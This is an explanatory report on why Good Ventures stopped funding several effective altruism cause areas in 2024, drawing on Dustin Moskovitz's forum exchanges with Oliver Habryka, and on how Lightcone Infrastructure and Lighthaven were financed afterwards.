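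Wild Animal Initiative had the longest notice, two years, partly because its three-year grant happened to start in mid-2023. Good Ventures had notified only the "immediately affected grantees", so someone who was about to apply for money to study insects, or to leave a job to start a group in a closed area, had to find out from the forum.

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the closed areas, which made it difficult to find out what they were. Users asked for a list almost at once. One said that small donors and future founders needed to know where money was about to run short, and another thought that leaving out something so obvious would attract more attention. By November the lack of a list still bothered people enough that they used the forum thread to ask organizations to report their own losses, so that donors could see where they were needed.

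Moskovitz defended the silence. When another user praised his detailed comments, he wrote that "Additional information is used as additional attack surface area". He later explained that he meant attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to debate the exact borders of the policy publicly and in private messages to him. He described their attitude as "give an inch, fight a mile" and chose to be "less legible instead". The time these arguments took was one of the main reasons for the withdrawal, so it would have been odd to prompt more of them with a detailed list.

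Some grantees may also have preferred silence. When the Navigation Fund, another foundation, offered to replace money for the affected animal groups, it did not publish their names either. Wild Animal Initiative understood that at least one charity saw appearing on such a list as a public relations risk. That is a good reason to keep organizations' names private, but it hardly applies to a list of areas. Good Ventures may also have had no precise list to publish. Even in October 2025, when it reopened some areas, Open Philanthropy still hoped to develop "clearer parameters" for what Good Ventures would fund.

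The best argument against secrecy is that Good Ventures, in its announcement, hoped other donors would take over some of the work, and donors can't do that if they don't know what the work is. Berger's post mentioned digital minds but not shrimp, wild animals or summer camps. Even people who followed the forum closely misunderstood the cuts. One user thought Good Ventures was cutting animal work to pay for AI, while another, Nick Laing, had assumed it was cutting only work on the long-term future.

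Vaguely defined exclusions also discourage work that they don't cover. A group that doesn't know exactly what is excluded, and has heard that it could lose all its funding for doing excluded work, will probably avoid anything close to it. Habryka told Moskovitz that the decisions were having this effect. Moskovitz trusted Habryka's sense of how people at Open Philanthropy felt, and accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it if he could.

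Good Ventures could have published a short list of areas, which would have given donors and applicants most of the information they needed without naming any charity. Moskovitz would then have had to argue about what each area covered, but he did that in the comments anyway.

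## Why Good Ventures withdrew, and the objections

Moskovitz would not publish a list of what he had closed, but he wrote a good deal about his reasons. His comments under Berger's post are probably the fullest public explanation from either donor. He later deleted his forum account, so they now appear as anonymous, as do those of at least one critic in the same discussion. An archived copy of his profile shows ten of his comments under his name, including his remarks on political retribution, insects, decoupling and people he loathes. His comments on "pain potential", digital minds and the San Francisco prosecutor Chesa Boudin are not among the ten, but they are recognizably his because the writer speaks as the donor and other users address him as Dustin.

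### Limited bandwidth and weak conviction

Good Ventures was stretched too thin, and it also wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt "more bought in" on. Forum users asked whether the donors were too busy or just unconvinced, and why research on digital minds would take more of a donor's attention than technical AI safety. One user thought "limited capacity" was a euphemism and that Good Ventures should admit it did not believe in some of these areas.

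Moskovitz saw the two problems as connected. He wrote that he spent some energy on nearly every cause area, and that this was harder when he lacked conviction. His example was insect welfare, where the money could have gone to chickens, cows or pigs instead. He had thought about it for a long time and believed he could be convinced, but he hadn't been yet. The sums were small, but there were more and more small areas like this one, and he would have preferred someone who felt strongly about them to "take the wheel".

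This helps explain why Good Ventures closed areas that made up less than 5% of its grants. A donor who is unsure about funding work on insects has to keep thinking about it whether the grant is for $100,000 or $10 million. Moskovitz wrote that during the years of fast growth, money had felt almost infinite and they had assumed that everything else was too. But energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". He wanted to spend more of these on AI safety for the time being, and hoped it would not always feel that way.

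They chose to drop areas that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential". Insects were an example of low conviction. He gave his national political work as an example of a burden he was willing to bear, though it made him anxious about retribution. He had spent more than $50 million to help elect Joe Biden in 2020 and was giving again in 2024. He called this "a stressful side hustle" and had hoped not to do it again.

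In that remark, Moskovitz was describing work that he believed in and kept funding. The stress of that work probably left him less patience for everything else, and so contributed indirectly to the withdrawal. He did not say that he closed any area because he feared retribution.

One forum user asked why Moskovitz and Tuna could not hand these burdens to Open Philanthropy, as they did with most of their grantmaking. The user suspected that Open Philanthropy looked for the best individual grants and did not take enough responsibility for how a large funder changes the field around it, so Good Ventures had to worry about that itself. Elsewhere in the discussion, Moskovitz said more bluntly that he had disagreed with how grants turned out too many times to trust by default, and that he did not "sufficiently trust" Open Philanthropy's judgment either.

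That may be the most important thing he wrote about bandwidth. A donor who trusts his advisers can fund dozens of areas he rarely thinks about, as Good Ventures apparently did for years. Once he stops trusting them on some kinds of grants, he has to evaluate those grants himself or stop making them.

### Why he rejected "PR risk"

Habryka guessed that the donors did not think the closed areas were valuable, and that Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. He also guessed that the donors had strong opinions about anything that could hurt their public reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might create more problems for them.

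Moskovitz replied that he generally thought all the areas were valuable, at least in expectation. But he called the guess about reputation and weirdness "basically right", and added that the harm affected the whole effective altruism movement, not just him and Tuna. He wrote that digital minds research encouraged people to think that worries about AI depended on machines becoming conscious, as in "Terminator scenarios", when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

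Many users took this as an admission that the withdrawal was about public relations (PR). Moskovitz then retracted the passage because readers seemed to have "universally misunderstood" what he was affirming. He said he had been pleased by the part of Habryka's sentence after "or", which he read as going beyond reputation. Habryka's later comments made him think Habryka had meant only PR, so he decided he had been wrong to agree. Habryka replied that he had meant much more than PR.

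Moskovitz later retracted his agreement with Habryka's guess, but he kept his concern about how research on digital minds affects the public's understanding of AI safety. He wrote that he considered digital minds "within the circle of moral concern" and had mentioned the research to show that he wasn't thinking only of himself, not to argue against it. He still believed that the costs he had in mind would be lower if a different funder supported the research and put effort into explaining it.

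Moskovitz was partly to blame for the misunderstanding. He had written about costs to the "movement/EA brand", which most people would read as costs to its reputation. An anonymous critic told him that he had probably been less clear than he realized, because his readers didn't know the background to his decisions. At one point Moskovitz wrote that speaking up at all had been a mistake, then apologized for his frustration and asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing him.

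He had good reason to care about the wording. He could have tried to solve a publicity problem with better publicity or by keeping his distance from risky grants. But if his problem was the work of making decisions, persuading people and defending the results, he needed other funders to share it. He thought the phrase "PR risk" made people overlook the need for other funders.

Two users tried to state Moskovitz's position. One described him as closer to virtue ethics than to utilitarianism, and said he did not want to keep funding things he didn't endorse and would rather do fewer things well. The other, Habryka, thought this left out that Moskovitz lost social and political capital each time he funded something he did not endorse, and then felt obliged to explain it. Moskovitz answered that endorsement described only part of the problem.

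### Responsibility and the Boudin case

Habryka thought Moskovitz was making his own life harder than necessary. In Habryka's view, a donor can give money to things he believes are good for the world without defending each one. People tolerate billionaires who spend fortunes on yachts, so Habryka thought they would surely tolerate one who didn't justify every grant.

Another forum user suggested that Good Ventures make a single large gift to endow a legally independent organization, which would then choose its own grants. If the organization funded something weird, Good Ventures could say that it had no control over the decision.

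Moskovitz had once proposed this himself. His team told him, "politely and quite correctly", that it was naive to expect critics to accept such a reply. He now said the world would hold Good Ventures responsible for whatever followed from its decisions, no matter who made the choices in between.

As evidence, Moskovitz cited the case of Chesa Boudin, a progressive district attorney whom San Francisco voters removed in a 2022 recall election. He wrote that people in the city knew him and Tuna as Boudin's supporters and largely reviled them for it. He had not voted for Boudin or in the recall. Their only connection to Boudin was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported him. They published a statement to clear this up, which "helped a little on the margin" but did not change the story much.

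He did not name the group, but it may have been Real Justice PAC, a political committee that works to elect reform-minded prosecutors. Open Philanthropy had supported it in April 2019 and later recommended another $750,000, which went to an account that could only pay for work outside California. LittleSis' *Chesa Boudin*, an entry in a database of political and business connections, lists Real Justice PAC as the sponsor of a committee against the recall and identifies Tuna and Moskovitz as the PAC's founders, whereas Open Philanthropy's page describes an ordinary grant. If this was the group, people in San Francisco blamed the donors even though the money could not be spent on work in California.

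The case is strong evidence that an intermediary won't protect a donor, but it is an imperfect test of whether an endowment would. If the group was Real Justice PAC, it existed to elect prosecutors like Boudin, so his opponents had some reason to blame its funders. An independent foundation with a broad mission would be further removed from any one controversy.

Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect the donors' reputation. He also disliked adding layers between a donor and a grant to hide their association, because people lose trust when donors do this. He had argued for an endowment many times because it would create a funder with its own judgment, but by June 2024 he thought it was too late. Moskovitz was sympathetic and thought they might return to the idea in some years if they couldn't get a real plurality of funders.

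An endowment would not have addressed another of Moskovitz's concerns. He wrote that everyone else had framed the debate as one about reputation, but he cared about "where I believe my responsibility lies". Even if nobody traced a grant back to him, he would know that he had paid for it. This is also why Habryka did not help his case by arguing that a grant did more good than harm. Moskovitz had already accepted leaving some value "on the table" so that he no longer had to answer for the rationality community.

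### Decoupling and the Manifest conference

His sharpest disagreement with that community was over decoupling, the practice of judging an idea apart from its associations or its author's other views. Habryka argued that work on AI risk requires decoupling because the subject is so complicated that people have to be able to follow an argument wherever it leads. Over a career, they will reach some conclusions that are taboo or bad for their reputation. He thought a funder should judge them by their consistency and by whether their predictions come true.

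Moskovitz agreed with the spirit of this, but not with how people practiced it. He thought it had become "a kind of purity test" that welcomed people with extreme opinions as long as they held at least one contrarian view that was true. He preferred to focus on the contrarian truths he considered most important. He wrote that if the rationality community wanted "carte blanche", it should find funders who sincerely believed in how it applied its principles.

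Habryka replied that he wanted an evaluation of his impact on AI risk, not unconditional support. He also thought Moskovitz had confused listening to someone with respecting them. In Habryka's view, the rationality community will listen to someone on one topic despite their unpopular opinions on another, but it is very selective about whom it respects in the long run.

Nathan Young, another forum user, thought LessWrong was about as edgy as the Effective Altruism Forum, which he did not consider very edgy. He wondered if Moskovitz was thinking of Richard Hanania, a right-wing writer whose views critics consider racist. Hanania had been a guest at Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Young thought it unfair to blame the rationality community for that, because Manifest was no more a rationalist event than an effective altruist one. Moskovitz disagreed.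 He thought it was rationalists who made room for such guests, through their norms of decoupling, even in spaces that belonged to others. He added that he could not control which norms effective altruism chose, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

Manifold, a prediction market company, had held the 2024 Manifest festival at the venue Lightcone runs in Berkeley. *Why so many "racists" at Manifest?* (2024) is the organizers' reply to a Guardian article and to critics on the forum. In it, one organizer took responsibility for inviting about 40 of the 60 special guests, including Hanania, and asked readers not to blame his colleagues or the venue. He wrote that he had looked for notable people who had something interesting to share and whom attendees would enjoy hearing.

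Maniano (2024) mostly had a great time at Manifest 2024 but found "a very problematic undercurrent" there. *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* argued for a stronger separation between effective altruism and the rationality community. It said effective altruists should at least demand that rationalists stop giving a platform to highly controversial figures whose ideas are far outside the mainstream.

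The dates make the 2024 festival an unlikely cause of the withdrawal. Maniano's post appeared on June 17, three days after Berger relayed a decision that the affected grantees already knew about. Good Ventures had also tried to deal with the problem grant by grant, which must have taken some time, before it closed whole areas. Moskovitz did say he no longer wanted to wake up to find that somebody he "personally" loathed had a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform". That comment fits this controversy well, but he did not name the person or the event.

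An earlier dispute is a better candidate. Manifold had also invited Hanania in 2023, and a speaker withdrew in protest. An organizer replied in Manifold's *In response to a Manifest conference speaker withdrawing* (September 1, 2023) that he had known about the controversy and had not made the decision lightly. That was nine months before the announcement, during the period when Habryka believes Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation. Moskovitz wrote that he did not want such things to happen "anymore", which suggests he had more than one experience in mind, but it is a guess that the 2023 invitation was one of them.

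It is also unclear how his money would have paid for the 2024 event. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy had already refused to fund anything at Lightcone except LessWrong, so any support for the venue that year would have been indirect.

Habryka wrote that a platform that works well will practically always host people whom its creators find despicable. He had found many people on LessWrong despicable himself, but he saw it as his job to let readers form their own opinions. He added that donors are also responsible for what they don't fund, and that if they put millions into a movement's growth but nothing into the places where its members argue and coordinate, they share the blame when it goes wrong.

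Moskovitz replied that he had long accepted he would not live up to Habryka's values and was "only trying to get back into integrity with" his own.

### Whether the withdrawal would help the movement

Moskovitz had watched effective altruism become "less and less appealing to other funders" and thought this was related to his problems with its fringes. Habryka argued nearly the opposite, that the weird ideas had brought in much of the money that did not come from Good Ventures. He named Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. He thought they had come because of groups like MIRI and LessWrong and because of open inquiry into neglected subjects such as wild animal suffering. He expected that without that work, fewer of the world's smartest and most ethical people would want to be involved.

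Moskovitz found it counterintuitive that these donors would have stayed away if Open Philanthropy had not funded such work. He also suspected a different approach could have produced a much larger coalition. He countered that Habryka had just watched the field's largest donor leave over these ideas, yet had concluded that "it is the constituents who are wrong!" Habryka conceded that he should learn something from this, but found it hard to discuss while they still disagreed about who was right.

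Habryka and Moskovitz were partly answering different questions. Tallinn was already supporting work on AI risk before Open Philanthropy began to fund it in 2015, which is evidence both for Habryka's claim that unusual ideas can attract rich donors and for Moskovitz's claim that they did not need his money to do so. Moskovitz's argument depends on the donors who looked at effective altruism and decided not to join, but neither man had evidence about them.

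Another user pointed out that almost all the bad press of the previous year was about areas that Good Ventures would continue to fund, mainly work on existential risks from AI. Moskovitz agreed that there would still be plenty of negative attention, but wrote that he came "from the 'less is less' school of PR". Habryka replied that there would also be less positive attention.

Nick Laing thought digital minds research posed a real but fairly small reputational risk. Even his highly educated friends found it strange to spend money on the welfare of future AIs, and he could imagine a damaging article about rich people in Silicon Valley who cared more about robots than about millions of suffering humans. But he noted that weirdness and bad publicity do not always go together. His example was Wytham Abbey, which he did not consider a weird purchase but which did a lot of harm because it seemed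 inconsistent with the movement's values.

An animal welfare advocate gave an example of the reverse, writing that Wild Animal Initiative would never have existed without people willing to explore a strange idea, but now looks to outsiders like a normal scientific research group. Some of the best current opportunities, such as stunning shrimp before slaughter, also came from this willingness. The advocate thought that groups worried about their image should distance themselves from effective altruism, which would be better than one funder imposing its PR strategy on everybody.

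If Good Ventures withdrew to protect its image, the lack of bad press counts against the decision. But it also makes that motive less likely, at least as the main one. A donor who mostly wanted to avoid hostile articles would have cut back on AI risk, but Moskovitz wanted to give it more of his attention. His rule about conviction and pain fits the choice better, since he was willing to put up with the criticism because he was convinced about AI safety.

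Some people also objected to his silence about the details. An anonymous critic had heard people describe Open Philanthropy as a shady group that made huge decisions after consulting only a few trusted insiders, and warned that neutral outsiders would believe this if the organization explained less. Another user, who was generally sympathetic to the donors, was sad that Open Philanthropy's public statements had begun to seem carefully worded to look good without saying anything false.

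Moskovitz wrote that the reason Good Ventures had not communicated more thoroughly on the forum was "Because we've communicated on the forum before". He was wary of giving explanations even before the withdrawal. In comments posted by April 2024, he asked a user who wanted more details whether it would be enough for a colleague to say there were good reasons not to give them, or whether the user would then ask for the reasons. Giving details did draw him into more arguments, but most of the people who trusted Open Philanthropy less because of its silence were not the people arguing with him.

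One user welcomed his hope for more funders but objected that new donors would probably care less than Good Ventures about the movement's reputation. FTX had spent money quickly on things that looked bad, which hurt Open Philanthropy too. Journalists would keep describing Lightcone's venue as an effective altruist one even if Good Ventures had nothing to do with it. The user concluded that the movement could have better publicity or a greater variety of funders, but probably not both.

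Moskovitz replied that spreading risky work across funders reduces some of the risks, some of the time. This reply is weak on the movement's reputation but much stronger on the burdens that fell on him personally, because another donor can take over decisions, arguments and a share of the blame. These burdens probably mattered more to him than the movement's public image, although he cared about both.

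### Donors who believe in the work

The most positive defense of the withdrawal came from the user who had complained about Open Philanthropy's carefully crafted statements. This user had at first felt that something was going wrong, but after reading Moskovitz's comments thought it was a step toward "things working as they should". In the user's view, people should support work they wholeheartedly believe in, and a donor who stops feeling that way because of bad publicity or other trouble has a legitimate reason to leave. The best projects would then attract donors with more conviction, though the user was nervous that some great projects would suffer in the meantime.

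Moskovitz hoped that other donors would make Open Philanthropy more independent of him. He thought his apparent power came from the lack of alternative donors, not from formal control. He offered to leave the board, where Good Ventures' directors held a majority, or to dilute his vote. When Habryka said that nobody could take Good Ventures' place, Moskovitz replied that Berger's team was already in touch with some possible donors.

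Habryka doubted that new donors should work through Open Philanthropy. He expected its staff to keep taking Moskovitz's reputation into account, even when advising other donors. He thought that if a donor with more than about $200 million appeared, some staff should leave and set up a separate organization. Another user found this too pessimistic, since many think tanks start with a single funder and gradually build their own reputations.

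The defense is persuasive as a general account of a healthy field, but less so when applied to June 2024, because Moskovitz himself no longer believed that more large donors were coming.

Some people thought Moskovitz's objection to the rationality community was simply moral. One commenter on a forum post about the 2025 podcast interview with Habryka argued that Moskovitz considered the community's views and actions racist and did not want to be morally responsible for supporting them. The commenter said that people often bring up reputation to avoid an endless argument about racism, and that Habryka then accuses them of caring more about appearances than the truth. The commenter admitted knowing very little about the history between the two men.

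Moskovitz's comments about integrity and about people he loathes support the idea that he had a moral objection, but they do not show that it was about racism, a word he did not use in his replies to Habryka. An objection to racism also could not explain why he stopped funding work on shrimp.

### Which reasons are documented

| Reason | Who gave it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limited bandwidth | Good Ventures and Moskovitz | Official announcement; archived profile |
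| Low conviction with high "pain potential" | Moskovitz | The insect example is in the archived profile; the phrase is in a comment that now appears as anonymous |
| Responsibility for what his money supports | Moskovitz | Archived profile; the Boudin comment now appears as anonymous |
| Too little trust in Open Philanthropy's judgment | Moskovitz | A comment that now appears as anonymous |
| Disagreement with decoupling | Moskovitz | Archived profile |
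| Costs to the wider movement | Moskovitz | Archived profile, on other funders; he withdrew the passage that mentioned the movement's brand |
| Hope that other donors would share the burden | Good Ventures and Moskovitz | Official announcement; archived profile |
| Fear of political retribution | Moskovitz | Archived profile, but about political work that he continued |
| Reputation as the main motive | Inferred by forum users | Moskovitz rejected this as too narrow |
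| Disbelief in the value of the closed areas | Inferred by Habryka and others | Moskovitz thought them valuable in expectation |
| Moral objection to racism | Inferred by a forum commenter | Consistent with his remarks, but he did not say it |
| The 2024 Manifest festival | A possible reading of his remark about platforms | The dates make it unlikely |

Moskovitz never ranked his reasons, and they probably differed from area to area. Responsibility and decoupling matter most as reasons for withdrawing from the rationality community, while his doubts about insects had nothing to do with either. He gave no specific reason for withdrawing from human genetic engineering. Tuna shared the decision and may have weighed things differently, so his comments are little evidence of her reasons.

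## Lightcone and other rationality organizations after the cut

Lightcone Infrastructure has fuller public accounts than any other organization that lost Good Ventures' money, because Habryka publishes them when he asks for donations. He is an interested party, but grant records confirm several of the most important figures.

### What Lightcone runs

Habryka has run the organization since 2017, when it was just the LessWrong team. It still develops and moderates LessWrong and runs the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site where researchers publish and criticize work on making AI systems behave as intended. In 2021 it began creating places for people to meet. It first ran rented offices in Berkeley, then bought a run-down hotel there and turned it into Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet for conferences and research programs. The purchase closed around November 4, 2022, a week before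 FTX filed for bankruptcy.

LessWrong costs more than $1 million a year and earns almost nothing. Habryka's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), the appeal he wrote after the withdrawal, estimates that advertising on the site would bring in about $40,000 a year, based on 20 million page views at about $2 per thousand. Lighthaven has paying customers. *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings* gives its opening prices as roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, with lower prices for projects Lightcone thought were good for the world.

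### The two Open Philanthropy grants

In September 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million over two years for Lightcone's general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, which copies Open Philanthropy's entry. Habryka lists the same sum in Lightcone's 2022 income but dates it August. That year Lightcone also received $4 million from FTX's Future Fund, $1 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and a construction loan from Tallinn.

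The next grant was smaller and narrower. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) lists $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects and $370,000 as an exit grant for the rest of Lightcone's work. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023) dates the award to October 2023.

So Lightcone had lost part of its support eight months before Good Ventures announced its withdrawal. The date also fits Habryka's account of the Lightspeed refusal. He overstated slightly when he wrote that only LessWrong could still get money, because the grant also covered exploratory projects. It is unclear whether the donors or the staff wanted the narrower grant.

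The 2023 grant nominally ran until about October 2025, but by late 2024 Lightcone had only about $200,000 in the bank, and Habryka wrote that it was no longer getting any money from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy had probably paid most of the grant early, and Lightcone had spent it. Habryka did not accuse Good Ventures of taking back anything it had promised, but Lightcone lost the grant that would have come next.

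Nobody knows how large that grant would have been. Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on several of the earlier ones, wrote in a comment on Habryka's 2024 appeal that because of Good Ventures' exit, Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone or how much to give. He was not sure what it would have decided. He thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for AI safety, but had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects. His comment supports Habryka's claim that staff valued the website, but not the idea that Lightcone was certain to get another large grant.

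### How much of the loss came from Good Ventures

Lightcone cut its annual spending from about $8 million to about $3 million, mostly in 2023, before the withdrawal. In June 2023, when Open Philanthropy was still Lightcone's largest funder, Habryka asked for $3 million to $6 million in *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*. He wrote that money had been tight since FTX collapsed, and he already planned to spend only $3 million over the next twelve months, after subtracting rental income.

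Most of the earlier spending was on buildings. Habryka put the previous year's total at about $10.5 million, including $6.25 million for renovating the campus and $2.25 million for the offices and some shared housing. LessWrong cost $1.2 million. About $3.2 million of the renovation money added to the property's value. Subtracting that from the total leaves $7.3 million, fairly close to his figure of $8 million a year.

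Lightcone stopped running the offices in early 2023. In a notice quoted in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, it told people that the housing would also close as the leases ended. It offered to put anyone who wanted to keep an office in touch with WeWork, the landlord. So Lightcone could have cut its spending sharply even if Good Ventures had changed nothing.

In his 2024 appeal, Habryka estimated the fall in Lightcone's income "extremely roughly". He wrote that two thirds of its funders had dropped out since 2022 and that another sixth of the money would go to paying for old work, which left one sixth. He was treating FTX, Open Philanthropy and SFF as equal thirds, but his list of income for 2022 gives different proportions. If Open Philanthropy's $4.5 million is spread over the two years it was meant to cover, Lightcone had about $7.25 million a year in grants, more than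 half of it from FTX.

| What Lightcone lost | Rough amount per year | When |
|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund grants | $4 million | November 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy's support for most work other than LessWrong | $950,000 | October 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy's remaining support | Up to $1.3 million | June 2024 |
| Half of SFF's grants | $500,000 | After the FTX settlement |

On these figures, the June 2024 decision accounts for about a fifth of the loss and FTX for about three fifths. These shares depend heavily on using 2022 as the starting point. Funding was unusually plentiful that year, when FTX was encouraging Lightcone to expand aggressively, and Habryka said Lightcone had spent far less in earlier years.

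The June 2024 decision affected Lightcone's finances at the time much more than the figure of a fifth suggests. Habryka expected Lightcone to need about $2 million a year in donations once it had caught up on its debts. Renewing Open Philanthropy's support for LessWrong at the 2023 rate would have covered almost two thirds of that. Lightcone had already become much smaller because of FTX, and Good Ventures then removed its largest regular source of money.

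### The FTX settlement

FTX's collapse also left Lightcone with a debt. The people winding up FTX tried to recover money it had given away, and sued over its payments to Lightcone. In June 2023 Habryka had guessed that this could cost Lightcone between nothing and $4 million, and he thought it morally owed about $1.5 million. The case settled for $1.7 million. Legal fees took another 15% of what FTX had given, or about $600,000 if Habryka meant the $4 million from 2022. He wrote that the legal defense took most of his energy in 2023.

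Tallinn and SFF's parent organization provided the $1.7 million as an advance on future grants. In return, Tallinn would pay only half of whatever SFF recommended for Lightcone, until the withheld halves added up to $1.29 million. SFF would therefore have to recommend $2.58 million before Lightcone received the full amount again.

SFF's 2024 round gave Lightcone $513,500, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant ASUgIfQ3EV* (2026). If that is the amount after halving, SFF had recommended about $1 million, and at that rate the repayment would take about two and a half years. SFF's grants were also limited because many of the people who choose them are friends of the Lightcone team. Habryka estimated that about half of them had been unable to recommend Lightcone in the past for this reason.

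Tallinn had helped pay a large bill and was asking for only about three quarters of the money back, so the halved grants were not a sign that SFF had lost interest. But Lightcone needed cash in 2024, and the repayments reduced its income from its one remaining large institutional funder.

### Lighthaven's costs and income

A company that Tallinn owns lent Lightcone $20 million to buy the hotel, which cost $16.5 million, and to pay for construction. The interest is $1 million a year. Tallinn is also one of Lightcone's main donors, and some of what other people give to Lightcone goes toward the interest.

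Habryka's figures for the cost of the renovation range from about $6 million to as much as $8 million. He wrote that about $3 million of it came largely from SFF and Open Philanthropy. If so, some of Moskovitz's money helped renovate Lighthaven, where Manifest invited the speakers people objected to, though Open Philanthropy later refused to fund the venue. That makes it easier to understand Moskovitz's complaint about finding that he had paid for a platform, although he never said he meant Lighthaven.

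Habryka originally expected Lighthaven to need about $1 million a year in donations to break even. Demand was much higher than he expected, but so were the costs.

| | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs and improvements | $0.8 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Interest | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
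| Revenue | $1 million | $1.8 million | $2.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Shortfall | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | None | $0.4 million |

Lighthaven missed Habryka's target of breaking even in 2025. It earned $600,000 more than he had forecast, but its costs other than interest were $1 million higher than he had forecast. About $300,000 of the 2025 costs was property tax, and Lightcone had applied for an exemption. If the application succeeds, Lightcone will get that money back and Lighthaven will have come close to breaking even.

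Much of the revenue depended on one customer. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, booked the campus for about five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million. It then decided to move its summer program to its own space. Habryka thought this would be good for Lighthaven in the long run, since MATS paid less per day than almost any other customer, but the move left a lot of dates to fill in 2026. Lighthaven projected revenue of $3.5 million for that year, although fall bookings were sparse as of June.

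Open Philanthropy also funds MATS, so some of Good Ventures' money probably still reached Lightcone as rent from MATS after Lightcone itself could no longer get a grant.

Lightcone has an unusual way of setting prices for organizations it knows well. It charges halfway between its estimated cost of hosting the event and the most the organizers say they would pay. If an event costs Lightcone $20,000 and is worth $40,000 to the organizers, they pay $30,000. On average, organizers value events at about twice Lightcone's cost, as in this example, or about 1.33 times what they pay.

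Habryka used this ratio to argue that Lighthaven was worth funding. By his estimate, expected revenue of $2.8 million meant it would produce about $3.7 million in value, more than it cost to run. The calculation is useful but depends on reports from organizers, who had a reason to give a low number because it would reduce their bill. It also measures value to the organizers, so it gives a donor who doesn't care about their events no reason to fund Lighthaven.

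### The appeals for money

Individual donors kept Lightcone running in 2023. Cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave $1 million, the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000, and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. Together, these gifts exceeded one year of funding from Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant, but emergency donors may not give again the next year.

In late 2024 Habryka asked for $3 million to cover the next twelve months. Two thirds of that was for interest, because Lightcone had postponed its $1 million November 2024 payment until March 2025 and had another due in November 2025. He set a goal for each million. The first would keep Lightcone running until May, the second until November and the third until the end of 2025.

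Some readers asked why Lightcone didn't spend less. One calculated from Habryka's budget that six staff members cost $1.4 million, or about $230,000 each, and suggested cutting their salaries in half. Habryka's policy was to pay about 70% of what people could earn in industry. He wrote that even if he dismissed all the specialist software engineers and a third of the core staff, spending would fall by only about 20%, since so much of the budget was interest. He also thought layoffs would badly damage a team he had spent years building.

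He budgeted for nine core staff in June 2023 and counted seven in late 2024, though he may have counted them differently. The team had grown by only about one person a year.

The appeal raised just over $2 million by the time it closed. Lightcone had prepared to borrow against a building worth about $1 million that it owned next to Lighthaven, but did not have to. SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that help the effective altruism community, gave more money in mid-2025. Their grants brought the year's donations to roughly the $3.1 million Lightcone needed. Of this, $400,000 covered Lighthaven's shortfall, $1 million went to the postponed interest, and $1.7 million paid for LessWrong and other projects.

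Lightcone seems to have remained at least as active after the cut. In 2025 it built the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how advanced AI might arrive, which had more than nine million views that year. It also worked on the launch of a book by MIRI's leaders, and LessWrong had its busiest year. But Habryka wrote that Lightcone had done less to build systems through which other donors could give money, largely because it could not afford the work. Such systems might have made AI safety groups less dependent on Good Ventures.

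By late 2025 Lightcone had less than a month of spending in reserve. Habryka asked for about $2 million to continue as before. He expected to shut Lightcone down and start selling Lighthaven if he could not raise about $1.4 million. SFF offered to match donations, but at 12.5% instead of 25% because of the FTX repayments.

Lightcone Infrastructure had raised $1,458,355 from 69 supporters through its donation page by August 2026, just above the minimum. The true total may be higher, since Habryka also accepted gifts in other ways. Supporters gave about $21,000 on average, so a few large gifts probably made up most of the money. Lightcone had replaced enough of Good Ventures' funding to survive, but it had to raise the money again every year.

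### What Open Philanthropy's surveys measured

Habryka's best evidence that Lightcone deserved the money came from surveys Open Philanthropy ran in 2020 and 2023. Open Philanthropy asked people it thought were doing promising work on AI safety and other catastrophic risks which organizations, people and programs had helped them enter the field or do better work. About 200 people answered the first survey and about 350 the second.

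For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy gave more weight to the answers of people whose work it expected to have more impact. It turned the answers into "impact points" for each organization and compared those points with the organization's costs. In the results that Habryka published, a point cost $9 at SPARC, $46 at LessWrong, $88 at 80,000 Hours, $223 at the Centre for Effective Altruism together with its forum, and $273 at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

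The ranking of these five organizations covered only part of the field. Open Philanthropy had chosen organizations partly by how easily it could get their budgets, and Habryka left out one that had done worse than LessWrong and had asked him to remove it. SPARC's figure also excludes the value of its volunteers' time, although volunteers did most of the work. Including it may not change the order, since that time would have to be worth about four times SPARC's cash costs before a point cost as much there as at LessWrong.

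In the published results of the 2023 survey, people named 80,000 Hours among their four most important influences about 125 times, university groups 90 times, and LessWrong 40 times, not counting the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder. They named Lightcone's other work 15 times. Habryka divided the numbers by rough budgets and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours.

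He called this an abuse of numbers and did not claim that it proved Lightcone was the best. The difference is too small to mean anything, because Open Philanthropy had rounded the counts to the nearest five, and the rounding alone could reverse the order. Someone who named both LessWrong and another Lightcone project would also count twice in Lightcone's total.

Both surveys have bigger problems as measures of cost-effectiveness. A respondent might credit LessWrong with starting their career even if they would have found the field a month later through a friend. The surveys also reached only people in the field whom Open Philanthropy admired. Someone who read LessWrong, disliked it and decided to avoid AI safety would not have received an invitation. Neither would the wealthy donors who Moskovitz believed had stayed away from effective altruism because of its fringes. If he was right, the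 surveys did not count the harm that worried him.

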